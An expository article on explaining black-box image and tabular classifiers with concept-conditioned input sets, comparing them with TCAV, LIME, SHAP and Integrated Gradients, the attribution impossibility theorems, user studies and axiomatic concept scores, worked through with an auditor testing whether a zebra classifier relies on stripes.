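# Explaining black-box models with inputs that express a chosen concept

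## Black-box models, concepts and concept-conditioned input sets

A concept-level explanation describes how a machine-learning model responds to a property that the person seeking the explanation can name, such as stripes in a photograph, a smile in a portrait or a complaint about service in a customer review. It belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make such models' behaviour understandable to people. The field's standard tools score the individual pixels or words of an input. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) consider it a basic weakness of these tools that their scores may mean little to a non-expert.

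Suppose an auditor has to examine an image classifier that recognises animals. She cannot inspect the classifier itself, but the vendor lets her submit photographs, and for each one the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for "zebra". She wants to know whether it relies on stripes, because if it does, it might miss a zebra in deep shade or mistake a striped deckchair for a zebra. To find out, she can only choose which photographs to send and how to compare their scores.

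### The basic terms

For this auditor the classifier is a *black-box model*. She can observe its output $f(x)$ for any input $x$, but not its weights (the numbers set in training), its activations (the intermediate values it computes) or its gradients (the rates at which the output changes as those values change). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the external regulator as the typical investigator with this level of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum that any audit should have, while *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) raises the concern that rigorous audits need more.

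*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) uses "black box" more loosely, for any model whose complexity hides its logic, including deep networks whose owners have all the weights. A method for black boxes in this sense may be useless to the auditor.

Even the strict sense of "black-box" has an unclear boundary, because interfaces differ in what they return. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* classes sampling probabilities, along with activations, as "grey-box" access. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, assume strict black-box access but still let the user see a score for every class. An auditor who received only the words "zebra" or "not zebra" could still compare how often each came up. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*,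 build their framework for a model with just two outputs. However, the auditor would miss any change too small to flip the answer.

A *feature* is one component of the input as the model receives it, such as a pixel, a word token or a column of a table. Stripes are not a feature in this sense, since no single pixel is striped. A *concept* is a human-understandable property that an input can have, lack or have to some degree, and a function $c(x)$ can represent it. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, let $c(x)$ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Feng and colleagues start their scale at −1, but this is only a difference in convention. More importantly, Feng and colleagues require the concept to be a property of the input that does not depend on the model's prediction. A deckchair, for example, is striped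 whatever the classifier predicts. Without this independence, the auditor's question would be circular.

Researchers also use "concept" for things that no person chose, such as clusters of similar images that an algorithm finds. The auditor's stripes are what Poeta and colleagues call a symbolic concept, an attribute that people define in advance, and somebody usually has to supply examples or labels for it. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, require that examples of a concept mean something to people on their own and that they resemble one another more than they resemble examples of other concepts. Images can meet the second requirement even when people disagree about what to call them. When 30 participants had to find the odd one out among six images, they succeeded 97% of the time with hand-labelled concepts and 99% with concepts that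 an algorithm had extracted. But when they had to name the extracted concepts, on average only 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. An auditor who labels her photographs "stripes" may therefore have collected examples of "fabric" instead.

The *reference distribution* $p(x)$ is the population of inputs over which an explanation is averaged. Feng and colleagues treat it as one of the three things any concept measure depends on, along with the model and the concept. For example, the same classifier could show a strong link between stripes and "zebra" in a collection of safari photographs, where many striped things are zebras, and hardly any link in a clothing catalogue, where none are.

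An explanation is *local* if it concerns one decision and *global* if it concerns the model's behaviour over a whole class or population. The auditor might ask whether stripes mattered for one photograph or for zebra photographs in general. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) prefer global explanations in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, partly because local explanations of two inputs from the same class can contradict each other. However, a global average can be zero even when stripes affect every photograph, if they raise the output on half of them and lower it equally on the other half.

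### A common recipe and three ways to obtain the inputs

Black-box methods that test a chosen concept mostly follow one course:

1. Name the concept.
2. Obtain inputs that express it, the *concept-conditioned input set*.
3. Obtain a *comparison set* of inputs without it.
4. Run the model on both sets.
5. Compare the outputs, in the simplest case by subtracting one mean from the other.

Most of the work lies in steps 2 and 3, and there the auditor can select, generate or edit.

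She can select inputs by searching a pool of existing photographs for striped ones. This requires a *concept detector*, a procedure that scores how strongly an input expresses the concept. Feng and colleagues use examples that carry concept labels and, where labels are missing, generate them with an image-captioning model. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses SigLIP, a vision-language model that represents images and phrases as comparable vectors. SigLIP ranks photographs by their closeness to a phrase such as "photo of a person smiling", and the top 50 form the set. Every selected input is real, but the photographs also contain whatever usually accompanies stripes.

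To generate images, the auditor has a *concept generator* make new ones with the concept set to the value she wants. The generator must be able to produce the right kind of image and must follow the instruction. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) trained its generator, a conditional variational autoencoder, on the classifier's own training data, which an outside auditor will rarely have. Text-to-image diffusion models have since made that data less necessary. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) combines one with a classifier that returns only probabilities, and uses none of the classifier's training data. Language models keep rewriting a prompt until the resulting images score highly for a class, so the procedure ends with concepts, whereas the auditor starts with one. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) also uses a diffusion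 model, together with a vision-language model that compiles a hierarchy of candidate concepts. The auditor can use the same kind of image generator with a fixed prompt of her own.

To edit, the auditor takes a real photograph and changes the stripes in it. The original and the altered copy form a *counterfactual pair*, two inputs meant to differ only in the concept. She needs one tool to find the concept in the image and another to alter that region plausibly. Russo and colleagues outline the object with a segmentation model that accepts text, then paint over it with an inpainting model. Tokas and colleagues retrieve images first, then hide the relevant patches by blurring them or filling them in. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent that uses a text-driven editor, which can change an attribute as well as delete an object.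 To test for stripes, the auditor would need to change the attribute by giving the zebra a plain coat. Stripes cover most of the animal, so masking them would mask the zebra too, and she would learn very little from a drop in the score.

All of these methods rely on a labeller or a second model instead of knowledge of the model's interior. Tokas and colleagues warn, for instance, that a vision-language model may represent "baldness" and "male" by similar vectors. A set of faces obtained with such a model to express "baldness" could partly express "male" as well, and $f(x)$ would not reveal this.

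### Conditioning and intervening

Selecting inputs that have a concept amounts to conditioning on it. The mean output over those inputs estimates $E[f(x) \mid c(x)=1]$, and subtracting $E[f(x) \mid c(x)=0]$ gives the *conditional contrast*, with nothing else held fixed. Intervening means setting the concept while keeping everything else about the input the same. Goyal and colleagues write this with Judea Pearl's do-operator, where $E[f(x) \mid do(c=1)]$ is the mean output when someone switches the concept on, whether or not the input would otherwise have had it. The difference $E[f(x) \mid do(c=1)] - E[f(x) \mid do(c=0)]$ is the *causal concept effect*. It can be larger or smaller than the conditional contrast when the concept tends to occur with something else that affects the output, which is called confounding. Selection alone estimates the conditional contrast, while editing and generation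 aim at the causal concept effect. Goyal and colleagues caution, however, that a generator can learn correlations from its training data and add a second concept when it is meant to add only the first. Their definition also assumes that one can change a concept and leave the rest alone, which is impossible for concepts that exclude each other.

### The starting point: TCAV

Kim and colleagues turned the idea of specifying a concept through a set of example inputs into a method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). Their main example is the auditor's question of how sensitive a prediction of "zebra" is to stripes, but they assume the user has access to the network's internals.

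The user collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. Neither set has to come from the training data, and "striped" need not be a label that the network was trained to predict. The user then picks a hidden layer $\ell$. Write $a_\ell(x)$ for the activations of that layer on input $x$, and $h_k$ for the rest of the network, from that layer to the raw score (the logit) for class $k$. Both sets of photographs go through the network as far as layer $\ell$, and a linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the striped set from those of the random set. The unit vector perpendicular to its boundary, on the striped side, is the concept activation vector $v_C$. For each zebra photograph the user computes a directional derivative,

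$$S_{C,k,\ell}(x) = \nabla h_k(a_\ell(x)) \cdot v_C ,$$

which is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move a tiny step in the striped direction. The TCAV score is the share of the class inputs $X_k$ for which this rate is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,\ell} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,\ell}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|} .$$

*Detecting Concepts*, Li's textbook chapter on the method, explains that a score of 0.8 means the striped direction raises the prediction for 80% of the zebra images. The score counts only the sign of each effect, so it does not measure how large the effect is.

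Training on any two sets of images yields a direction, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different batches of random images, and keep a concept only if a t-test rejects a mean score of 0.5. This test removed "dotted" for zebras, although the concept had scored highly at one layer. Thirty images per concept from a search engine were enough to find that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested for the class "dumbbell".

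The comparison set shapes the result as much as the concept set does. In one variant, Kim and colleagues replace the random photographs with dotted and meshed textures, so the direction separates stripes from other patterns rather than from photographs in general. Tokas and colleagues consider this dependence a defect because the score can change even when the model's outputs do not. Their criticism is reasonable, but a plain difference between mean outputs on two sets also depends on the comparison set. Editing only partly avoids the problem, because the result then depends on what is painted over the gap.

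The auditor can send the two example sets to any model that accepts photographs, since they are ordinary inputs. But finding $v_C$ requires the activations $a_\ell(x)$, and computing the derivative requires the gradient of $h_k$, while a query returns only the final value $h_k(a_\ell(x))$. She also can't approximate the derivative by taking a small step along $v_C$ in the hidden layer, because the interface accepts photographs, not activations, and there may be no photograph whose activations equal those of a given zebra photograph plus a small multiple of $v_C$.

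A user with only black-box access is limited to comparing whole inputs, which changes the question somewhat. TCAV starts from images of zebras and measures whether a little more stripe would raise the zebra score. With a concept-conditioned set, the user instead starts from images of striped things and measures how high they score as zebras. Feng and colleagues connect the first measurement with the necessity of a concept and the second with its sufficiency.

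Kim and colleagues checked TCAV against a test that uses only a network's outputs. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often a random word replaced the correct caption. To find out whether a network used the picture or the caption, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. All four networks relied mainly on the picture to recognize cabs, but for cucumbers their reliance on it varied with the captions used in training. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern.

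Later evidence is less favourable to TCAV. Tokas and colleagues ranked concepts by how far the predicted probability fell when they hid annotated regions in images, then compared this ranking with TCAV's. The rank correlation (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation) was between 0.19 and 0.32 across three networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and between 0.03 and 0.12 on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes. They acknowledge that this benchmark closely resembles their own method, so the figures are weak evidence that TCAV is wrong. The figures do suggest that sensitivity along a hidden direction differs from the change in output when a concept is removed, and that the auditor should not expect her results to match the TCAV scores that the vendor could compute.

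## How feature attribution works and where concept-level explanation differs

The auditor could also ask, without concept sets, which parts of a single photograph raised its zebra score. *Feature attribution* addresses this question by assigning each input feature a share of the model's output. For images, software usually displays the shares as a coloured overlay called a heatmap or saliency map. Researchers have tested these maps on people far more often than concept-level explanations. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of medical-imaging models. Of these studies, 37 included attribution and six included concept-level explanations.

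### How the main methods work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, relies on the idea that even a complicated model may behave almost linearly close to a single input. To explain one zebra photograph, the auditor would take these steps:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. (In a text, the units would be words.)
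2. Make many copies of it and hide a random selection of patches in each.
3. Submit every copy and record its zebra score.
4. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which patches are visible.

Write $z_j = 1$ if patch $j$ is visible in a copy and $z_j = 0$ if not, $x_z$ for the copy itself and $\pi_x(z)$ for its weight. The fit then chooses the coefficients $w$ that minimise

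$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\Big(f(x_z) - w_0 - \sum_j w_j z_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 ,$$

where the last term discourages large coefficients. The attribution of patch $j$ is $w_j$, which is roughly how much the score rises when the patch is visible. It depends on how the auditor cut up the photograph and how she set the weights, and a second run with different random copies can give somewhat different numbers.

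Shapley attribution replaces the linear fit with a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied it to models in 2017 under the name SHAP. Begin with every feature hidden, reveal the features one at a time in a random order, and note how much the expected output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the change it brings, averaged over all possible orders. Let $N$ be the set of all $p$ features and $v(S)$ the expected output when the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the rest are hidden. Then

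$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big] .$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. The values add up to the difference between $f(x)$, the output for this photograph, and the average output. Computing the exact sum is impractical even for a small image, because it runs over every subset of features. The image experiments in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) therefore use an approximation that hides pixels in blocks.

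Gradient saliency measures the rate at which the raw score for class $k$ changes with the pixel at position $(a,b)$, without hiding any part of the image. Kim and colleagues write it as $\partial h_k(x) / \partial x_{a,b}$. The auditor has no access to gradients, but she could approximate this one by changing a pixel slightly and querying the model again, provided the interface returns enough decimal places. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would take about 50,000 queries. A variant called Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image, often black, to the photograph. Its attributions, like Shapley values, add up to the difference in output between the two images.

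### What to put in place of a hidden feature

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so hiding a pixel means replacing its value with another. If the replacement is black, hiding one of a zebra's black stripes barely changes the image, so the stripe gets an attribution near zero no matter how much the classifier depends on it.

Drawing replacements from the reference distribution avoids a fixed colour, but the draw can be marginal or conditional. *Marginal* replacement draws the hidden features regardless of the visible ones, while *conditional* replacement draws them only from inputs that match the visible ones.

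Suppose an image has two binary pixels that always match, with 00 and 11 equally likely. The model outputs the value of pixel 1. On the input 11 the output is 1, against an average of 1/2, so the two attributions must add up to 1/2. Under marginal replacement, revealing pixel 1 raises the expected output by 1/2 and revealing pixel 2 never changes it, so the attributions are 1/2 and 0. Under conditional replacement, revealing either pixel also determines the other. Whichever is revealed first gets the full 1/2, so averaging over the two orders gives each pixel 1/4.

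Conditional replacement has credited a pixel that the model ignores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite work by Merrick and Taly and by Janzing and colleagues in which conditional replacement gives large attributions to completely irrelevant features. Marginal replacement avoids this by running the model on 01 and 10, but these inputs never occur, and the model's behaviour on them may be arbitrary. Marginal replacement is therefore suited to finding out what the model uses, and conditional replacement to finding out what we can infer about the output from a feature. The conditional contrast from the previous section behaves like conditional replacement here. It equals 1 for "pixel 2 is on", although switching pixel 2 alone would not change the output.

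### Two models with the same attributions

In a simple example, two models classify images of four binary pixels in a row, and all 16 possible images are equally likely. Model A outputs 1 on the striped images 1010 and 0101, and model B outputs 1 on 1100 and 0011, where one half is lit. Both output 0 on all other images. Because the pixels are independent, marginal and conditional replacement give the same results.

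Consider A's output on 1010. The other image on which A outputs 1 is 0101, which differs from 1010 in every pixel, so keeping even one pixel rules it out. The expected output therefore depends only on how many pixels stay visible:

| Pixels kept | Possible images | Images with output 1 | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 2 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

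A pixel adds 0 if it comes first in the order, 1/8 if second, 1/4 if third and 1/2 if last. Each position is equally likely, so every pixel gets

$$\phi_j = \tfrac14\left(0 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac12\right) = \tfrac{7}{32} .$$

The four values sum to 7/8, which is the output, 1, minus the average, 1/8. For B's output on 1100, B's other image, 0011, also differs in every pixel, so the table is the same and every pixel again gets 7/32. Any score that uses only the values $v(S)$, including scores for pairs of pixels, is therefore the same for both models.

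Replacing pixels with black changes the numbers but doesn't make them more helpful. Under either model, each lit pixel gets 1/2 and each dark pixel gets 0, so the heatmap is a copy of the image at half brightness.

To compute the conditional contrast for stripes, let $c(x) = 1$ for 1010 and 0101 and $c(x) = 0$ for the other 14 images. Model A has a mean output of 1 on the striped images and 0 on the others. Model B has a mean of 0 on the striped images, and on the others it outputs 1 twice in 14:

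$$\text{A: } 1 - 0 = 1, \qquad \text{B: } 0 - \tfrac{2}{14} = -\tfrac17 .$$

The example somewhat favors the concept score, because the auditor happened to name exactly the pattern that A detects. If she had named "two pixels lit" instead, six images would have had the concept, each model would have output 1 on two of them, and the contrast would have been 1/3 for both. She should also not read −1/7 as evidence that stripes suppress B's output, because B outputs 0 on most other images too.

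The attributions would differ if she sent the same image to both models. On 1010, each pixel's attribution for B is −1/32. But she already knows from the outputs of 1 and 0 that the models disagree about this image, and four equal attributions don't explain why.

### Units, vocabulary and scope

The four-pixel models differ in an arrangement of pixels, which attribution cannot record because it gives each pixel a single number. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin et al., 2023) describes this as the gap between knowing *where* the important features are and knowing *what* they are. A bright patch over a zebra's flank in an attribution map could mean that the classifier responded to the stripes, the contrast, or the curve of the body.

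Feature attribution doesn't require anyone to name concepts, because its units come with the input format. Anyone who looks at the highlighted patch and concludes "stripes" has supplied a concept, and the map can't be used to check whether it is the right one. In the concept method, the auditor chooses "stripes" beforehand and tests it, but her score covers only concepts that somebody named. If the classifier relied on the dry grass behind the zebras, a contrast for stripes would not reveal this and might attribute the grass's effect to the stripes.

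The two approaches also differ in scope. LIME explains one input at a time. Bodria and colleagues class SHAP as both local and global, because users can average its values over many inputs. Averaging works well for tables, where a column such as income means the same thing in every row, but poorly for photographs, where the pixel at a given position may show a zebra in one and sky in the next. Kim and colleagues point out that a user of saliency maps has to look at many pictures to reach a conclusion about a whole class. A concept contrast is already an average, so auditors learn little from it about any particular photograph unless they edit that photograph to make a counterfactual pair.

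Feature attributions and concept explanations can both look more trustworthy than they are. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that networks with random weights can produce saliency maps similar to those of trained networks, so a sensible-looking map may reflect the image more than the model. Concept explanations carry a similar risk because they use familiar words. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) starts from the premise that human-understandable concepts aren't in themselves evidence of trustworthy behaviour. Its case study on retinal images found that the reliability of concept explanations varied substantially between concepts, datasets and extraction methods.

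### When the concept is itself a feature

The difference in units disappears when the concept is already a feature. Suppose a bank's model has a binary column for "has defaulted before", which is 1 for a fraction $q$ of applicants and adds $\beta$ to the output whatever the other columns contain. If the columns are independent, the column's Shapley value is $\beta(1-q)$ for an applicant who has defaulted and $-\beta q$ for one who hasn't. These values differ by $\beta$, which is also the conditional contrast and the causal concept effect. But if the columns are correlated, the conditional contrast also reflects other ways in which people who have defaulted differ, such as having lower incomes.

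A concept that fills a region, such as a collar or a hand, can become a feature if the user treats the region's pixels as one unit. LIME's patches are a crude version of this, and *MorphoSHAP* (2026) also attributes the output to blobs instead of single pixels. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives grouping some theoretical support by proving that attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, while attribution to groups can succeed. But grouping doesn't help in the four-pixel example, because the stripes take up the whole image and a group of all four pixels gets the same attribution, 7/8, under both models.

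Researchers who have access to a network's internal activations can treat concepts as features more generally. Fel and colleagues approximate a layer's activations as a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by a coefficient. To measure each concept's importance, they apply an ordinary attribution method to the coefficients. They prove that several standard methods, including Integrated Gradients, reach the best possible scores on three measures of faithfulness at the second-to-last layer.

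*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of explanation in a single heatmap. Its method locates each concept in the image, blanks it out, and weights the concept's map by the resulting drop in the predicted probability. A common test of a heatmap is to delete pixels in order of their attribution and measure how fast the model's confidence falls. Lower scores are better. For a ResNet50 network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the combined map scored 8.49, compared with 9.53 for the best pure saliency method. The difference is modest and reflects only how well the maps find influential regions.

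### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a large family of attribution methods, an attribution of zero can be no better than a guess for predicting whether changing a feature would change the model's output. For example, if a watermark on an X-ray has an attribution of zero, a radiologist could be wrong to conclude that changing the watermark wouldn't change the diagnosis.

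The family consists of methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions always sum to $f(x)$ minus the mean output over a baseline distribution. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The failure is easiest to explain for a model with one feature, where completeness fixes the attribution at $f(x)$ minus the mean output. Changing the model only outside a small interval around $x$ can give the mean output, and therefore the attribution, any value without affecting the model's behaviour near $x$. Conversely, adjusting two models far from $x$ can give them the same attribution even if one rises near $x$ and the other falls.

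Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a statement about hypothesis tests. A user wants to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near $x$, for instance "the output does not change with this feature" and "it rises", and sees only the attribution. *Specificity* is the chance that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* the chance that she rejects it when the second is true, each taken over the worst case among the possible models. The theorem is that

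$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity} ,$$

which is exactly what she could achieve by tossing a coin without looking at the model.

The result requires the feature to vary continuously, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that a discrete feature with more than a few values would also do. The baseline must put some probability outside the interval around $x$, for which one training example may be enough. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near $x$ with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition and linear models do not. The four-pixel example falls outside the theorem because its pixels are binary, but it separately illustrates how attributions can lose information.

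Complete and linear attributions can mislead even when the model isn't constructed as a counterexample. For models of the form $ax^n - x$, with a suitable baseline and $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of such an attribution at $x = 1$ disagrees with the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time.

The other answer is a set of experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks, drew 20 test examples and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They then checked whether the attributions predicted if the output rose and if it was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients and LIME, which lack the completeness property, did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. The image results seem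 to me weaker evidence against heatmaps than they might appear, because the experiments varied single pixels and hardly anyone reads a heatmap to learn about one pixel. The theorem, however, also applies to groups of features.

These results show that a feature's share in the difference from a baseline doesn't determine what would happen after a small change. Attributions may still be correct about that share, which is the quantity they define. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that gradients do determine the effect of a change that is small enough.

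For larger changes, they recommend querying the model directly. With a watermark of ten pixels, and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, roughly 20,000 queries would detect a 1% change in output over 90% of the time without false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A concept comparison takes a similar approach, since the user varies the thing she cares about and looks at the outputs, but it lacks this guarantee. Its score is also an average, so two models that behave quite differently can get the same score, as the "two pixels lit" example showed.

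### What people learn from the explanations

Kim and colleagues tested whether people could learn from saliency maps what the researchers had found with TCAV scores, using networks trained on pictures with captions written into them. They recruited 50 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and used two of the four networks and two kinds of map, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image). Each participant completed six tasks. In each task, they saw four images with their maps and rated on ten-point scales how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

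Participants using the maps correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. For one network, they thought the caption mattered more for recognising cabs, when the picture did.

The experiment is good evidence that people misread saliency maps, but it does not compare those maps with TCAV, because no participant saw a TCAV score. Participants also had to judge the balance of colours by eye. Someone who already had "caption" in mind could instead have added up the attributions inside the caption's rectangle, which is attribution to a named group of features.

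Few studies directly compare attribution maps with concept-based explanations. The closest that Ud Din and colleagues found were separate studies of prostate MRI. In one, ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly for trust, understandability and usefulness, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. A companion study, also with ten radiologists, found that the maps did not improve lesion detection. Seven radiologists who worked with interactive concept-based explanations reported better understanding and trust, and scored lesions more accurately. The studies had different designs, so factors other than the type of explanation could also explain the difference. In another study, five gastroenterologists preferred concept-based explanations to gradient-based ones.

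The largest study in the review, with 118 participants, compared attribution maps with generated images that would flip the model's prediction, not with concepts. The generated images did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Two other sizeable studies each tested a single kind of explanation. In the first, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map, but the map's added contribution was not statistically significant. In the second, a trial of concept-based explanations for obstetric ultrasound, 46 clinicians at six hospitals found the explanations useful in about three quarters of cases, an encouraging result but only a measure of opinion. In a study of six clinicians, concept scores and example-based explanations raised confidence in the model's incorrect predictions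 as well as its correct ones.

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that concept-based explanations show more promise than attribution maps for supporting decisions. I would give this limited weight because they rated 31 of the 51 studies as having a high risk of bias, and the median study had ten clinicians. Also, the concept-based methods they counted are TCAV and concept bottleneck models, which are networks that first predict named concepts and then use those to predict the class. Someone who can only send queries can't use either, so the review contains no test of the auditor's method.

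Other recent studies compare explanations of the same kind. Elisha and colleagues asked 58 people to match a highlighted concept to one of five candidates. They chose correctly 72% of the time with *ConEx*, compared with 58% and 34% with two older concept methods. The 43 participants in the *MorphoSHAP* study compared four types of heatmap. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), people could correct the concepts a bottleneck model had predicted. Their corrections made the concepts more accurate and increased trust, but had little effect on the accuracy of the final answers.

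A fairer comparison would measure *simulatability*, which is how well people can predict a model's outputs after seeing explanations of it. *ConSim* (2025) reports no earlier work that applied this test to concept explanations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment on heatmaps in which a control group saw maps of whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of the classifier. These maps made people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions, so a heatmap can mislead people even when it contains no information about the classifier.

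### The case for attribution

The evidence above is a reason not to trust a heatmap on its own, but attribution does two things that a concept score can't. It addresses a single case, and it at least indicates where in that input to look. A concept score averages over thousands of inputs, and that average may be irrelevant when the classifier misses one particular zebra or a bank turns down one particular applicant.

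A heatmap can also reveal cues that nobody thought to name. An auditor who had a list of concepts ready for the captioned pictures (stripes, wheels, green skin) might never have thought to test the captions. A heatmap with a bright band along the bottom edge would have suggested that test. The band could be a false alarm, as it was for the participants who overrated the importance of the captions on cabs, but checking takes little work. The auditor can name the caption as a concept, collect pictures with and without one, and compare the scores.

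## From the model's outputs to a concept score

To compare pictures with and without a concept, an auditor has to reduce hundreds of outputs to one number. The auditor could measure what share of the pictures classified as "zebra" have stripes, what share of the striped pictures are classified as "zebra", or how strongly the two are associated. For the same classifier and photographs, one of these scores can be high while another is negative. Feng and colleagues try to narrow the choice by asking which properties any concept score should have.

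### Three axioms

They code the output $f(x)$ as +1 if the model predicts the class and −1 if it doesn't, and let $c(x)$ run from −1 (concept absent) to +1 (concept present). $M(f,c,p)$ denotes the measure, where $p$ is again the reference distribution.

Their first axiom, *linearity over examples*, requires each input to contribute separately, so that $M$ is a sum:

$$M(f,c,p) = \sum_x m\big(f(x), c(x), p(x)\big) .$$

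How much stripes matter in one photograph can't depend on what another photograph shows.

*Recursivity* concerns the probabilities. Suppose one photograph has probability 0.02, and the auditor replaces it with two photographs of probability 0.01 each that have the same output and the same amount of stripe. Nothing relevant has changed, so $M$ should stay the same. For fixed $f(x)$ and $c(x)$, this means that $m(p_1 + p_2) = m(p_1) + m(p_2)$. Splitting an input into $b$ equal parts therefore gives each part $1/b$ of the contribution, and putting $a$ of the parts back together gives $a/b$ of it. The contribution must be proportional to the probability, at least when probabilities are fractions of whole numbers, and so

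$$M(f,c,p) = \sum_x p(x)\, s\big(f(x), c(x)\big)$$

for some function $s$. In other words, $M$ is the average of a score that depends only on the output and the concept. To estimate it, the auditor can draw photographs from the reference distribution, query the model and take the mean. She doesn't have to train anything, as she would for TCAV.

The remaining axiom, *similarity*, requires $s$ to be high when $f(x)$ and $c(x)$ are close and low when they are far apart. Many functions do this, so the axioms allow a whole family of measures, unlike Shapley's axioms, which allow only one attribution. Feng and colleagues list what different similarity functions mean as a question for further research.

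### Three measures and one example

They propose three measures:

$$\text{symmetric: } E[f(x)\,c(x)], \qquad \text{class-conditioned: } E[c(x) \mid f(x)=1], \qquad \text{concept-conditioned: } E[f(x) \mid c(x)=1] .$$

For a graded concept, the last measure uses inputs where $c(x)$ exceeds a threshold. Only the symmetric measure strictly has the form the axioms require. The other two divide by the number of predicted zebras or the number of striped images, so each photograph's contribution depends on the others.

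Suppose the auditor has 1,000 images with these counts:

| | Predicted "zebra" | Predicted "not zebra" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Not striped | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The three measures are

$$\text{class-conditioned: } \frac{90-10}{100} = 0.80, \qquad \text{concept-conditioned: } \frac{90-110}{200} = -0.10,$$

$$\text{symmetric: } \frac{90+790-110-10}{1000} = 0.76 .$$

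The class-conditioned value of 0.80 means that 90% of the predicted zebras have stripes. Feng and colleagues read this measure as the *necessity* of the concept, since the classifier rarely predicts "zebra" without it. The concept-conditioned value of −0.10 means that the classifier predicts "zebra" for 45% of the striped images, and they read this as the concept's *sufficiency*. The value is negative because the classifier predicts "zebra" for fewer than half of the striped images, not because stripes count against "zebra". It predicts "zebra" for only 1.25% of the images without stripes, so the conditional contrast between the two shares is about 0.44. An auditor who uses the concept-conditioned measure without a comparison set would miss this strong association.

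The symmetric value of 0.76 is high mainly because most images have neither stripes nor a zebra prediction. The measure counts these as agreements between output and concept, and they make up 790 of the 880 agreements. If stripes and predictions were unrelated but had the same totals, the expected value would still be 0.48. A teapot that appears in ten of the images, none of them a predicted zebra, would score 0.78, slightly more than stripes.

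The class-conditioned measure has a different weakness. Nearly all real zebras have stripes, so any accurate zebra classifier will score highly on it, even one that relies on ear shape. Feng and colleagues partly address this by also computing the measure with the true labels in place of the predictions and comparing the results. They used a-Pascal, a collection in which people have labelled each image for 64 concepts. A logistic regression and a random forest were both 87% accurate there, but tails, torsos and legs were visible in more of the images that the forest classified as cats, while eyes were visible in more of those that the logistic regression classified as cats. They also trained a network with two different optimisers. With AdamW, the images classified as motorbikes contained "leg" more often and "engine" less often than images of real motorbikes. They interpret this as the network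 giving too much importance to legs, but the measure only shows what was in those images. A network that classified images of cyclists as motorbikes would produce the same pattern.

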